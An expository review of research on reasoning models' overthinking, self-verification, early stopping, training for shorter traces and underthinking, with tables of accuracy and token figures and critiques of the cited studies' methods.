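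Using the model's own answer removes the need for an answer key, but the answer counted as found may be wrong. The measure also ignores any changes between the first match and the end. In the table above, the first match is at S2, but the forced answer then changed five times. The true share of reasoning after the model had settled must therefore be lower than 41% to 52%, though it's hard to say by how much.

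The share also varies greatly with the task. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded where R1-Distill-Qwen-14B first gave an answer, right or wrong. Based on their averages, 22% of its output came after that point on a set of logic questions, 53% on AIME 2024, and 77% on a letter-counting task with instructions in Chinese. The AIME figure is about three times the 18% for QwQ-32B-Preview, but the models differ, and Dang and colleagues count from the first answer while Chen and colleagues count from the first correct one.

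Min and colleagues tested five models, all from 2025, so their figures may not hold for the models of late 2026. The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found a large share of decorative steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces, but those steps can come anywhere in a trace, not only after the answer has been found.

### When a right answer gets lost

Extra reasoning uses more tokens, and it can also lead a model from a correct answer to a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) separate these two cases in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut each trace after every line, force an answer by adding a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly got it, and record the answer the model gives. They count any reasoning after the first correct forced answer as overthinking, which is "verbose" if the final answer is still correct and "harmful" if it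 is wrong.

Most of their tests use models that reason about images. On average, about 10% of these models' traces were harmful by this definition. The rates were higher for two text-only models:

| Model and questions | Ended right | Right at some point, ended wrong | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 22.1% | 28% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 20.3% | 24% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 33.3% | 36% |
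| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 33.3% | 46% |

The last column is the number of lost answers divided by the number of traces that were right at some point. Caldarella and colleagues conclude that Qwen3 could have scored 91.7% on AIME 2025 if it had stopped at the right moment each time. They acknowledge that nobody could use this as a stopping rule, since choosing that moment requires the answer key.

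Some of these "lost" answers were probably only guesses, especially on GPQA, where each question has four options. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their image tests, harm was more common on open questions, where guessing is harder (24% of the questions that a model got right at some point), than on multiple-choice ones (11%). That is a reasonable point, but the two kinds of question may also differ in difficulty.

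Lucky guesses explain less on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, yet Qwen3 got 25% of these problems right with no reasoning and InternS1 got 11%. When Dang and colleagues made three models answer AIME 2024 problems without reasoning, they scored 3%, 0% and 0%. Qwen3's training data may have included some of the 2025 problems, or the model may have kept reasoning after it was prompted for an answer. The samples also look small, since all of Qwen3's AIME percentages are multiples of one-twelfth and all of InternS1's are multiples of one-eighteenth, which would fit 12 and 18 problems.

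Caldarella and colleagues had another model compare the last correct point with the ending in 4,842 harmful traces, all from the image tests, to see what went wrong. The most common faults were misreading the image and changing the answer without a good reason. Calculation errors were never the largest group for any model on any test. In one trace, the model correctly counted six missing bricks, then claimed that only two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five.

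They also report that a model's chance of still being correct falls to about 20% once it has gone on for a hundred lines past its first correct answer. This is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because only long traces get that far, and those mostly come from questions the model was unsure about.

### Trying many answers or rechecking one

Models differ in what they do with the extra reasoning. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025), Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split traces into pieces that each contain an answer. They then drew graphs in which each distinct answer is a node, and combined the graphs for similar questions. Two patterns appeared where models proposed at least three different answers.

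Qwen3-235B was an "Explorer". It could reach the right answer at almost any stage, and it often went on to try other answers. Three others, Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, showed "Late Landing". Their early answers were nearly always wrong, and they usually reached the right one last, then rechecked it repeatedly.

The patterns affect how extra reasoning changes accuracy. On questions about dates, such as finding the date a given number of days later, Qwen3-235B was right 63% of the time when Zhang and colleagues stopped it after eight pieces of reasoning, but only 53% when it ran to the end. Qwen3-32B stayed at about 84% either way. Extra reasoning can therefore lead an Explorer to replace a right answer with a wrong one, while for a Late Lander it mostly wastes tokens.

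Zhang and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero. DeepSeek found that this setting makes long outputs more repetitive, so the models might recheck less at their usual settings.

Zhang and colleagues define overthinking as reasoning that continues after the gain in accuracy from another piece of it falls below a chosen threshold. This is better than treating everything after the first correct answer as waste, because it allows for checks that improve accuracy on average. But the definition applies to a group of questions rather than a single trace. It also depends on the threshold, which they set at 0 for Qwen3-235B and 1 for Qwen3-32B after looking at the results.

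### Why do models carry on?

Dang and colleagues suggest that a model starts with a rough guess and keeps reasoning when its result disagrees with that guess. To measure the guess, they had models answer each question 64 times without reasoning. They then split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the final answer. Across three models and three sets of questions, traces were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger gap.

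Difficulty could produce the same result, since hard questions lead to both bad guesses and long traces. So Dang and colleagues measured how much reasoning came before the first answer. On letter counting and logic questions, that amount was about the same whether the guesses were close or far off. The extra length came after the first answer, as their explanation predicts.

They also deleted the question from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's input as soon as the model gave its first answer, then let it continue. This shortened the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%. On AIME 2024, the average output fell from 10,796 tokens to 7,706, and accuracy rose from 63.3% to 66.7%, a gain of one problem.

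This shows that much of the later reasoning depends on the question still being there, but not that the initial guess causes that reasoning. A model without the question can't reread the conditions or start again with another method, so it would probably write less even if it had never made a guess. The paper's other experiment tests the effect of the guess more directly, by training a model to make particular guesses. Wrong guesses led to more overthinking, and accurate ones led to less.

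Training may also cause models to keep reasoning after they have found the answer. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, point to GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. GRPO gives every sentence in an output equal credit, so when the output succeeds, it also rewards the sentences after the answer. This alone doesn't favour long endings, because GRPO penalises the ending of a failed output as much as the rest of it. Long endings become more common only if they occur more often in successful outputs.

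Wei and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. For the same question, successful outputs repeated their final answer more often than failed ones, and words related to checking became more common both before and after the first correct answer. But when they trained three finished reasoning models further with ordinary GRPO, the traces became 2% to 9% shorter. Equal credit may help create the habit early in training, but doesn't seem to make the habit steadily worse.

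### What early stopping saves and costs

A program that could tell when a model had found its answer could stop the model there, which researchers call early exit. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for doing this. Some stop the model when it seems confident or when new steps add little information. Others train a small predictor to estimate from the model's hidden states whether its current answer is right, or prevent the model from writing words such as "wait".

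The next table compares several rules. Zhang and colleagues tested the first three on their date questions and measured length in words. Min and colleagues tested the rest across their five test sets and measured length in tokens.

| When the program stops | Model | Length saved | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two rechecks in a row | Qwen3-235B | 52% | 52.9% | 62.2% |
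| After two rechecks in a row | Qwen3-32B | 53% | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| After three rechecks in a row | Qwen3-32B | 38% | 83.8% | 80.2% |
| When successive forced answers agree | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82% | 58.0% | 35.1% |
| When the model is confident (DEER) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 22% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| When steps repeat and the answer is stable (PUMA) | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36% | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| When steps repeat and the answer is stable (PUMA) | Qwen3-30B | 28% | 81.7% | 82.5% |

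Stopping after two rechecks raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy by 9 points but lowered Qwen3-32B's by 15, because the answer Qwen3-32B had reached by then was often provisional and wrong.

Agreement between forced answers is a poor signal of when to stop, for the same reason. Min and colleagues marked the first point in each complete trace where three forced answers in a row agreed. The answer there was wrong 64% of the time, and in about 55% of those cases the model later corrected itself. Stopping there would have lost the correct answer in roughly a third of the traces, and a rule based on high confidence would have lost it in roughly a fifth.

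These rates seem inconsistent with the results for DEER, which relies on confidence but hardly lowered accuracy for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The difference may arise partly because DEER asks for an answer only where the model is about to write a word such as "wait", while Min and colleagues checked after every step, which creates many more chances for a false alarm. Early stopping also preserves some correct answers that the model would have gone on to change. But asking for answers uses tokens, and on GPQA Diamond DEER made the Nemotron model use four times as many as it would have without interruption.

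Min and colleagues' method, PUMA, asks the model for an answer less often. A small embedding model compares each step with the one before. The program asks for an answer only when a step looks like a repetition, and it stops the reasoning if the answer has high confidence and is the same at the next repetition. A fallback ends traces that keep repeating themselves late on. Across all five models, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens, after counting those used to ask for answers.

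Its accuracy gains are doubtful, though. The average weights each test set equally, and the largest gain for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 10 points on AIME 2024, amounts to three problems. On OlympiadBench, accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points for each of the three models that Min and colleagues report in detail. Some of the savings also have little to do with finding the answer early. Without the fallback, the saving for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B drops from 36% to 23%, and more than half of the traces that the fallback stopped would have ended wrong anyway.

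Caldarella and colleagues report that early stopping makes harmful overthinking, in which a trace reaches the right answer but ends on a wrong one, more common. Stopping after five identical forced answers cut their image models' traces from 17.2 lines to 8.9 and accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, while the harmful share rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. These figures are inconsistent, because accuracy plus the harmful share is, by their definitions, the share of traces that were ever right, and cutting the same traces short can't raise that share from 76.6% to 82.7%. The reported rise in harm is therefore harder to trust than the loss of accuracy.

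### Training models to write less

Another option is to train the model to give shorter responses, so that no program has to monitor it. Chen and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview answer each training question ten times, kept the correct responses, and shortened them. They then trained the model to prefer the shortened responses to its longest ones.

Cutting everything after the first correct solution reduced the model's token use on MATH-500 by 58%, but accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.0%. Keeping the next correct solution as well, so that the text still included an example of rechecking, reduced token use by 45%, with accuracy at 92.8%. (The paper's introduction gives this reduction as 48.6%, which matches its results for ASDiv.) On AIME 2024, keeping both solutions reduced token use by 46%, and the model solved one fewer of the 30 problems.

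Wei and colleagues edit traces during reinforcement learning. When an output contains the correct answer and then continues, they find the first sentence after which the model can finish cleanly, delete the rest of the reasoning, and have the model write its final response from there. An edited output that is still correct scores 1, an unedited correct one 0, and a wrong one −1. If a group contains eight correct originals and eight correct edited copies, the average score is 0.5, so training makes the edited copies more likely and the longer originals less likely. Training does not penalize the opening that an original shares with its edited copy, because that part led to the answer.

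On three Qwen3 models, this editing cut reasoning tokens by 22% to 28% on average across mathematics, science and programming questions. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.2 points for the two smaller models and fell by 1.0 point for the largest. Ordinary GRPO lowered the largest model's accuracy by 2.1 points, so the editing may not have caused that loss. A general penalty on length cut tokens by only 2% to 6% and lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points.

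The reductions were smaller on programming questions (8% to 17%) than on mathematics (22% to 32%), probably because all the training problems were mathematical. On a selection of AIME 2024 problems, most of the reduction came from the reasoning after the first correct answer, and the reasoning before that answer shrank much less.

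## How often does checking correct a mistake?

To correct a mistake by checking, the model has to start a check, detect the error and repair it. Suppose S6 in the 360 example had given 26. The model might have gone straight to its answer, or checked only the factorisation and found it correct, or noticed the bad multiplication but made another mistake when redoing it. The answer would be wrong in each case, but a model that never checks needs a different remedy from one that checks and misses the error. The number of corrections also depends on how many mistakes there are to find.

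### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tracked the candidate answers in reasoning traces from the first one onward. They collected 3,427 rollouts from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of competition mathematics problems. They used the larger gpt-oss model to go through each trace line by line and list the candidate answers in order, and a program to mark each answer right or wrong. They call the text between two successive candidates a "reflection" and sort reflections into five types.

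| Change in the answer | Example, where 24 is right | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Right to right | 24, then 24 | confirms |
| Wrong to the same wrong answer | 26, then 26 | confirms |
| Wrong to right | 26, then 24 | corrects |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 26, then 22 | changes, still wrong |
| Right to wrong | 24, then 26 | loses a right answer |

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, and in most cases under 2% corrected one. Reflections used between 16.8% and 47.8% of a model's tokens and raised its accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The averages in the paper's detailed results give 15% to 41% of tokens.)

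The 2% figure makes checking look nearly useless partly because of how reflections are counted. Gpt-oss is instructed to treat every restatement of an answer as a new candidate, so S10 in the 360 example would count as a reflection that confirmed 24, although it checks nothing. Most reflections also start from a right answer, so there is nothing to correct.

The share of wrong first answers that end up right is more informative. The last column below estimates this as each model's gain in accuracy divided by its share of wrong first answers. The estimates are net of the right answers that became wrong.

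| Model | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers corrected, net |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |

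The averages combine very different results for easy and hard problems. By the same calculation, checking corrected a net 29% to 67% of wrong first answers on MATH-500, but at most 9% on AIME 2024, where one model lost slightly more right answers than it gained. Checking seems to work best on problems the model can already solve, where a wrong first answer is more likely to be a slip than a misunderstanding.

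Some of the apparent corrections on MATH-500 may be extraction errors. If the first candidate answer is misread, it would usually count as wrong, and the next correct reading would look like a correction. People reviewed 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%, and the 6% they rejected is more than any model's average gain. AIME answers are harder to misread because they are whole numbers.

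Kang and colleagues also stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a small detector found a candidate answer. This used 30% fewer tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, so the model gave about a quarter more wrong answers. When they let the model continue to a third candidate on questions where a correction was predicted, accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, but the token saving shrank to 24.5%. The detector probably stopped some traces too early, because on AIME 2024 stopping lowered accuracy by 4.2 points, even though Qwen3-8B's first answers were only 0.4 points less accurate than its final ones.

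### Why do traces full of checks make good training data?

Models learn more from traces that contain many checks, which is odd if checks seldom change an answer. To find out why, Kang and colleagues took traces by R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the correct answer and contained it more than six times. They cut each trace at each of its first six candidate answers and had the original model write a final response from there. The six resulting training sets each had 28 million tokens, so the set with one candidate answer per trace covered more questions (6,754) than the set with six (3,405).

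They trained two general models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on each set. With Qwen3-8B's traces, training on six candidate answers gave an average accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. With R1's traces, the gain was 3.8 points, and corrections accounted for more of it, at 1.15 points.

Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show the student model several ways to solve the same problem, which helps it choose a good method from the start. But traces that keep returning to the right answer are poor material for teaching a model to correct mistakes, because they contain few mistakes.

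A second experiment used about 6,000 problems for which Qwen3-8B had written both a trace with a correction and a trace that only confirmed right answers. It trained Llama and Qwen models on these traces, varying the share with corrections from none to all. The share made no clear difference to accuracy or to the chance that the next candidate answer after a wrong one was right, which stayed at 5% to 6% for Llama and 4% to 5% for Qwen.

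Reinforcement learning also helped mainly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. First answers improved by 4.6 points in one model and 7.7 in the other, while the contribution of later reflections grew by 0.3 and 0.1 points.

### Checks before the first answer

A right first answer may itself depend on checking. Suppose the model in the 360 example had written 2²·3²·5 in S5, noticed that this equals 180, and fixed it before working out 24. Kang and colleagues would record a right first answer and no correction.

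Lee and colleagues distinguish local verification, in which the model questions a step and corrects it within the next few steps, from global verification, in which it re-examines the whole solution after finding an answer. They found an average of 19.1 local checks and 6.1 global ones per trace, so Kang and colleagues' design probably misses most of the checking that models do.

Local checks also seem to improve the reasoning. When the model explicitly corrected an earlier step, a judge rated 64% of the original steps and 84% of the corrected ones as right. The corrected steps led to the right final answer 20% of the time, compared with 5% for the originals.

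The judge rated nearly two-thirds of the steps that models corrected as already right. One possible reason is that it saw only the linked steps, so it could approve a step that followed correctly from a false premise. Models may also replace sound steps unnecessarily. Because these figures cover only checks that ended in a correction, they don't show how often a local check finds an error.

*Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often checking corrects a mistake. The study used GPT-5 to label the steps in four reasoning models' traces on mathematics problems, and separated "rethinks", which change the approach, from "rechecks", which test an intermediate result. For Qwen3-8B, rechecks made up 40% to 58% of the reflective steps, and the share was larger on the easier test sets. Between 85% and 95% of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

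The remaining 5% to 15% found an error, several times the rate Kang and colleagues report for reflections after an answer. If the rate also applied to the 19.1 local checks per trace Lee and colleagues counted, a trace would contain one to three corrections before its first answer. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models and definitions. The rate is also uncertain. When Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label 10,000 rechecks from another set of competition problems, about 30% had found or corrected an error.

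*FoE* (2026) also finds that early checks are more effective than later ones. In traces by Qwen3-8B, 67.1% of the attempted corrections in the first solution were genuine. In later solutions, most were fake corrections or refusals to correct.

One reason may be that late checks repeat the work they are supposed to test. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) finds that after reaching an answer, R1 and QwQ mostly repeat their earlier reasoning and add little new information. A model that misread the question will probably misread it again. But S9 in the 360 example could expose an error in the first method, because it counts pairs instead of multiplying exponents.

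### What happens when a model can't recheck?

Long and colleagues also measured the value of rechecks by preventing them. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, a program inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no checking and to move on. The program did not interrupt changes of approach. In a second version, it looked up 30 similar past rechecks and intervened only if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. The table gives averages over five test sets.

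| Model | Accuracy, normal | All rechecks suppressed | Selected rechecks suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% |

Suppressing every recheck shortened the traces by 11% to 13% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Suppressing only selected rechecks shortened them by 8% to 9%, around 70% to 75% of the full reduction, while accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for the third. This suggests that a program can predict many of the useless rechecks from the kind of calculation involved.

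However, the loss from full suppression comes only partly from missing checks. The inserted sentence also states that the model's result is fine, which is misleading whenever the result is wrong. And the tests with altered numbers showed that a model can write a check without using it.

### Does the model miss the error or fail to repair it?

Several studies find that models fail to correct their mistakes mainly because they don't notice them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reached this conclusion after testing four small open models, none of them trained for long reasoning. The models were also poor at fixing errors, solving fewer than 40% of the problems even when they knew where the error was.

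Reasoning models are better at finding errors in a text that someone gives them than in their own work. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model located the error in 57% to 92% of cases, depending on the task, and reasoning models as a group did much better than GPT-4. But asking a model to find an error strongly hints that there is one, and a model checking its own work doesn't get that hint.

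A model's internal activity may contain signs of an error that don't appear in the text. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple predictor on hidden states to tell right traces from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong trace, it ranked the right one higher 95% of the time, compared with 59% for a classifier that used only the text. The models rated their confidence in wrong traces at 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as for right ones (4.87).

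However, the predictor already reached 79% at the first reasoning step, before most errors could have occurred, so it may partly be detecting that a question is hard. Steering the model with this signal also failed to correct the errors.

Models can't detect some errors by reasoning alone. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) tested a procedure in which models drafted an answer, wrote questions to test it, answered them separately and then revised the draft. Their error rate on the formation energies of materials was 29.5% with the procedure and 31.3% without it, a difference reported in the paper as no improvement. A model that doesn't know the right value can't find it by questioning itself, but it can look it up with a tool.

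### The cost of false alarms

A check can also make a right answer wrong. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, had eight models judge their own answers, find the first bad step in any they rejected, and continue from just before it. In a single check, the models rejected 68.3% of their wrong answers but also 33.1% of their right ones. In the end, they corrected 6.2% of their wrong answers and made 10.9% of their right ones wrong. At those rates, any model that starts with more than about 36% of its answers right will end with fewer right answers.

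Requiring nine checks to agree before rejecting an answer cut false alarms to 5.4%, but the checks then caught only 34.7% of wrong answers. The models still lost 6.0% of their right answers and corrected just 3.5% of their wrong ones.

When a program with the answer key decided which answers to reject, the same procedure raised accuracy by 20% to 40%. Some of that gain comes from repeated guessing, because the program rejected each wrong answer and stopped at the first right one. On a multiple-choice question, this would help even a model that learned nothing from the rejections.

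Models without an answer key did better if they went back to their original answer whenever the checks and corrections failed to settle. They were especially likely to lose a right answer in those cases, so going back turned the average loss into a small gain.

### Ten agents with a command line

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, separately measured how often agents start a check, detect an error and repair it. The ten agents are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands, so they can test their work by running it. Each attempted the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times.

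Three language models read each record and marked where the agent first had a complete solution, whether it then checked the solution, and what the check showed. The researchers replayed the commands up to the first complete solution in a fresh environment and ran the official test on the result. This let them compare what the agent's check had shown with whether the solution was correct.

In one task, the agent had to complete a proof that *n* + *m* equals *m* + *n*. It wrote a full proof and ran the proof checker, which reported an error on line 13. The agent had used an assumption in the wrong direction. It rewrote that step and ran the checker again, and the proof passed.

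| Question | Average | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent check a complete solution? | 99.5% | 98–100% |
| Does the check detect a wrong solution? | 61.4% | 49–72% |
| When the check shows an error, is there one? | 92.7% | 85–99% |
| Does the agent repair an error it has detected? | 49.4% | 24–76% |
| When the check finds no error, is the solution right? | 51.5% | 30–67% |

Agents almost always check their work, so telling them to check more often would help little. When a check reports an error, the error is usually real, but passing a check is weak evidence that a solution is correct, because about half of the solutions that passed were wrong.

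These last two figures depend on how often the first solution is wrong, which was 68% of the time. If an agent's first solutions were right 90% of the time, with the same detection rate and about 9% false alarms, only about 43% of the errors it reported would be real. The 93% precision therefore doesn't carry over to easier tasks.

Stronger agents were better at repairing mistakes but not at detecting them. Qwen3.5-9B detected 70% of its wrong solutions and repaired 24% of those, while GPT-5.5 detected 50% and repaired 75% of those. GPT-5.5 probably detected a smaller share because it makes fewer obvious mistakes, so those that remain are harder to detect.

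The study probably understates detection, because it records only the results of the first round of checks. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose by 29 points, from 49% to 79%, but errors that the agent detected in that round and then repaired account for only about 19 of those points. Much of the rest must come from solutions that passed the first round but that the agent fixed later.

Across all ten agents, accuracy rose from 31.9% at the first complete solution to 57.3% at the end. This 25-point gain is far larger than the 1.4 to 3.5 points that Kang and colleagues found in mathematics. An agent's first solution is often an untested draft, and running it gives the agent new information, whereas a model checking its own arithmetic usually has only its own text to work from.

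### Can training improve checking?

Training a model to solve problems doesn't reliably teach it to judge whether its solutions are correct. *FABSVer* (2026) reviews several studies in which models trained on problems with checkable answers tended to accept their own wrong solutions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained a model to judge answers, with no reward for solving problems. The model answered each question eight times, and a program marked the answers. The model then received equal numbers of right and wrong answers and earned a reward for telling which were which.

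| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained to judge had shorter traces than those trained to solve, and solved about as many problems. A trained 7-billion-parameter model also recovered more often when Chen, Wang and colleagues gave it the start of a solution with errors added, which suggests that it was detecting errors as it worked.

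The advantage of training to judge may shrink in larger models. Training to judge improved the smallest model's judgements of another model's solutions by 16.7 points, while training to solve improved them by 0.4. For the largest model, the gains were 5.0 and 4.4 points. That model also did worse on AIME 2025 after training to judge (11.7%) than after training to solve (18.1%). For all three models, alternating between the two kinds of training gave average accuracy 0.9 to 2.5 points higher than training only to solve.

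Luo and colleagues trained agents to check and repair solutions by learning from a stronger model, GLM-5.2. The smaller agent worked until it had a complete solution, then GLM-5.2 took over to check and repair it. The smaller agent learned only from GLM-5.2's part. This raised the accuracy of three Qwen3.5 models by 10 to 17 points, 4 to 9 points more than training on GLM-5.2's complete solutions to the same tasks.

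On average, about 7 points of the improvement came after the first complete solution and 5.5 from better first solutions. Kang and colleagues found almost no improvement in correction. One possible reason is that they trained their student models on corrections of Qwen3-8B's mistakes, while Luo and colleagues used corrections of the students' own mistakes. In a separate test with the smallest student, accuracy was 33.3% after training on repairs to its own solutions and 29.2% after training on repairs to GLM-5.2's, although results varied by a few points between runs.

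### When is a check worth its cost?

A check that changes nothing can still be worth making, just as a smoke alarm can be worth buying if there is never a fire. Its average value depends on the errors it corrects, the right answers it loses and its cost:

value = (chance of error × detection × repair − chance of being right × false alarm × loss) × worth of a right answer − cost

In an example with invented numbers, a model's first answer is wrong 10% of the time. A check detects 40% of the wrong answers, and the model corrects half of those. The check also wrongly flags 2% of the right answers, and the model changes a quarter of those to wrong answers.

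- Gain: 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.020
- Loss: 0.90 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.0045
- Net: 0.0155, or about 1.6 more right answers per 100 checks

Only 2 checks in 100 correct an answer. But if a check uses 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, it costs one cent and pays for itself when a right answer is worth more than about 65 cents. A right answer is probably worth less than that for a trivia question and much more for a calculation in an engineering design.

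A check that finds no mistake still gives a user slightly more reason to rely on the answer. With these numbers, an answer that passes is right 93.6% of the time, compared with 90% before the check.

If the first answer were wrong only 1% of the time, the gain would fall to 0.002 and the loss would rise to about 0.005, so the check would do more harm than good even if it used no tokens. Repeating the same check also adds little, because each repeat uses as many tokens but tends to miss the same errors, so a first check can be worthwhile even when a fifth is not.

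In Kang and colleagues' results, Qwen3-8B used an average of 3,305 tokens per question after its first answer and gained 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. That works out to about 94,000 tokens, or 94 cents at the same price, for each additional right answer. On MATH-500 the figure was about 45,000 tokens. On AIME 2024 it was about 900,000, but the gain there was so small (about 4 rollouts in 960) that the true figure could be very different.

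## Do models abandon good approaches too early?

In the 360 example, the model stops listing pairs at S4, although the full list would also have led to 24. The switch does no harm because the second method works. If it had failed, the model could have missed the right answer by leaving the list early. Researchers use the term "underthinking" for leaving a promising approach before following it far enough to succeed.

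Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied QwQ-32B-Preview and two versions of R1 on GPQA Diamond, AIME and the hardest MATH-500 problems. To divide responses into thoughts, they read QwQ's responses and collected phrases that signal a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B to find such phrases in every response and classify each one as a real change or only a habit of style.

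On average, wrong answers contained 418% more switches than right ones and 225% more tokens, so length accounts for much of the difference in switches. Wrong answers were about 3.25 times as long but contained about 5.2 times as many switches, which means the models switched about 1.6 times as often per token.

Problem difficulty may explain much of the rest, as it can for abandoned steps. The models produced more thoughts per response at each harder level of MATH-500, and harder problems also lead to more wrong answers.

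### How the underthinking score works

Wang and colleagues therefore looked for wrong responses in which the model had once been on the right track. Their underthinking score is the share of a wrong response that comes after its first correct thought, averaged over all wrong responses:

score = average of (1 − tokens up to the end of the first correct thought ÷ all tokens)

A thought counts as correct if it could lead to the right answer, even if the model didn't finish it. A response with no correct thought scores zero, on the grounds that the model didn't understand the problem.

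In one example, QwQ is given two equations that resemble those of ellipses centred on (0, 0) and (20, 11). Its first thought takes 411 tokens and makes a sound start by noting this resemblance and setting the two expressions equal. The model then goes through 24 more thoughts and ends with a guess, after 7,681 tokens in all. The score is 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946.

Average scores ranged from 37% to 76%, and more accurate models didn't always score lower. R1 scored higher than QwQ on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond but lower on AIME 2024, where its 37% average is based on only eight wrong responses.

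### Could the judge's mistakes explain the correct thoughts?

Two models distilled from R1 were each given the problem, a thought and the right answer, and rated their confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if either model gave it the top rating. By this standard, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought.

To test the judge, Wang and colleagues gave it the final thoughts from QwQ's responses to 90 AIME problems, 35 of them correct and 55 incorrect. The judge recognised 82.9% of the correct thoughts, but it also accepted 10 of the 55 incorrect ones, or 18.2%. That error matters because a single false acceptance is enough to put a whole response in the 70%. If a response contains *n* incorrect thoughts and nothing else, then:

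chance of at least one false "correct" = 1 − 0.818ⁿ

This reaches 70% with six thoughts, about 87% with ten, and over 99% with 25, as in the response about the ellipses.

The calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. If something about a problem causes the judge to err, it may accept many thoughts on that problem and none on others. In the extreme case where it accepts all or none of the thoughts on each problem, the chance stays at 18% however many thoughts there are.

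The estimate also assumes that the judge is as reliable on early thoughts as on final ones. It may be less reliable on early thoughts, because a final thought usually states an answer that the judge can compare with the right one. An early thought may only restate the problem, and a capable judge that knows the answer could finish the solution itself. The error rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 55 thoughts. A true rate of 10% would give a 65% chance of at least one error in ten thoughts, and a rate of 30% would give 97%.

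Mistakenly judging incorrect thoughts to be correct would raise the underthinking score. In responses made up entirely of incorrect thoughts of equal length, these false acceptances alone would produce an average score of about 30% with five thoughts, 52% with ten, and 73% with twenty. These figures cover most of the range that Wang and colleagues report.

The early thoughts may still have been right, and the start on the ellipses looks sound. But the 70% figure is weak evidence of how often models abandon a good approach. Resampling would be a better test because it would measure how often the original model reaches the right answer when it continues from each thought.

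### A penalty on switching words

If models switch too early, discouraging them from switching should help. Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" by 3 during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This divides the odds of such a word by about 20, so a probability of 30% would drop to about 2%. They chose these settings by trying different values on AIME problems from 2022 and 2023.

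| Model and questions | Switching words per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 (hardest) | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |

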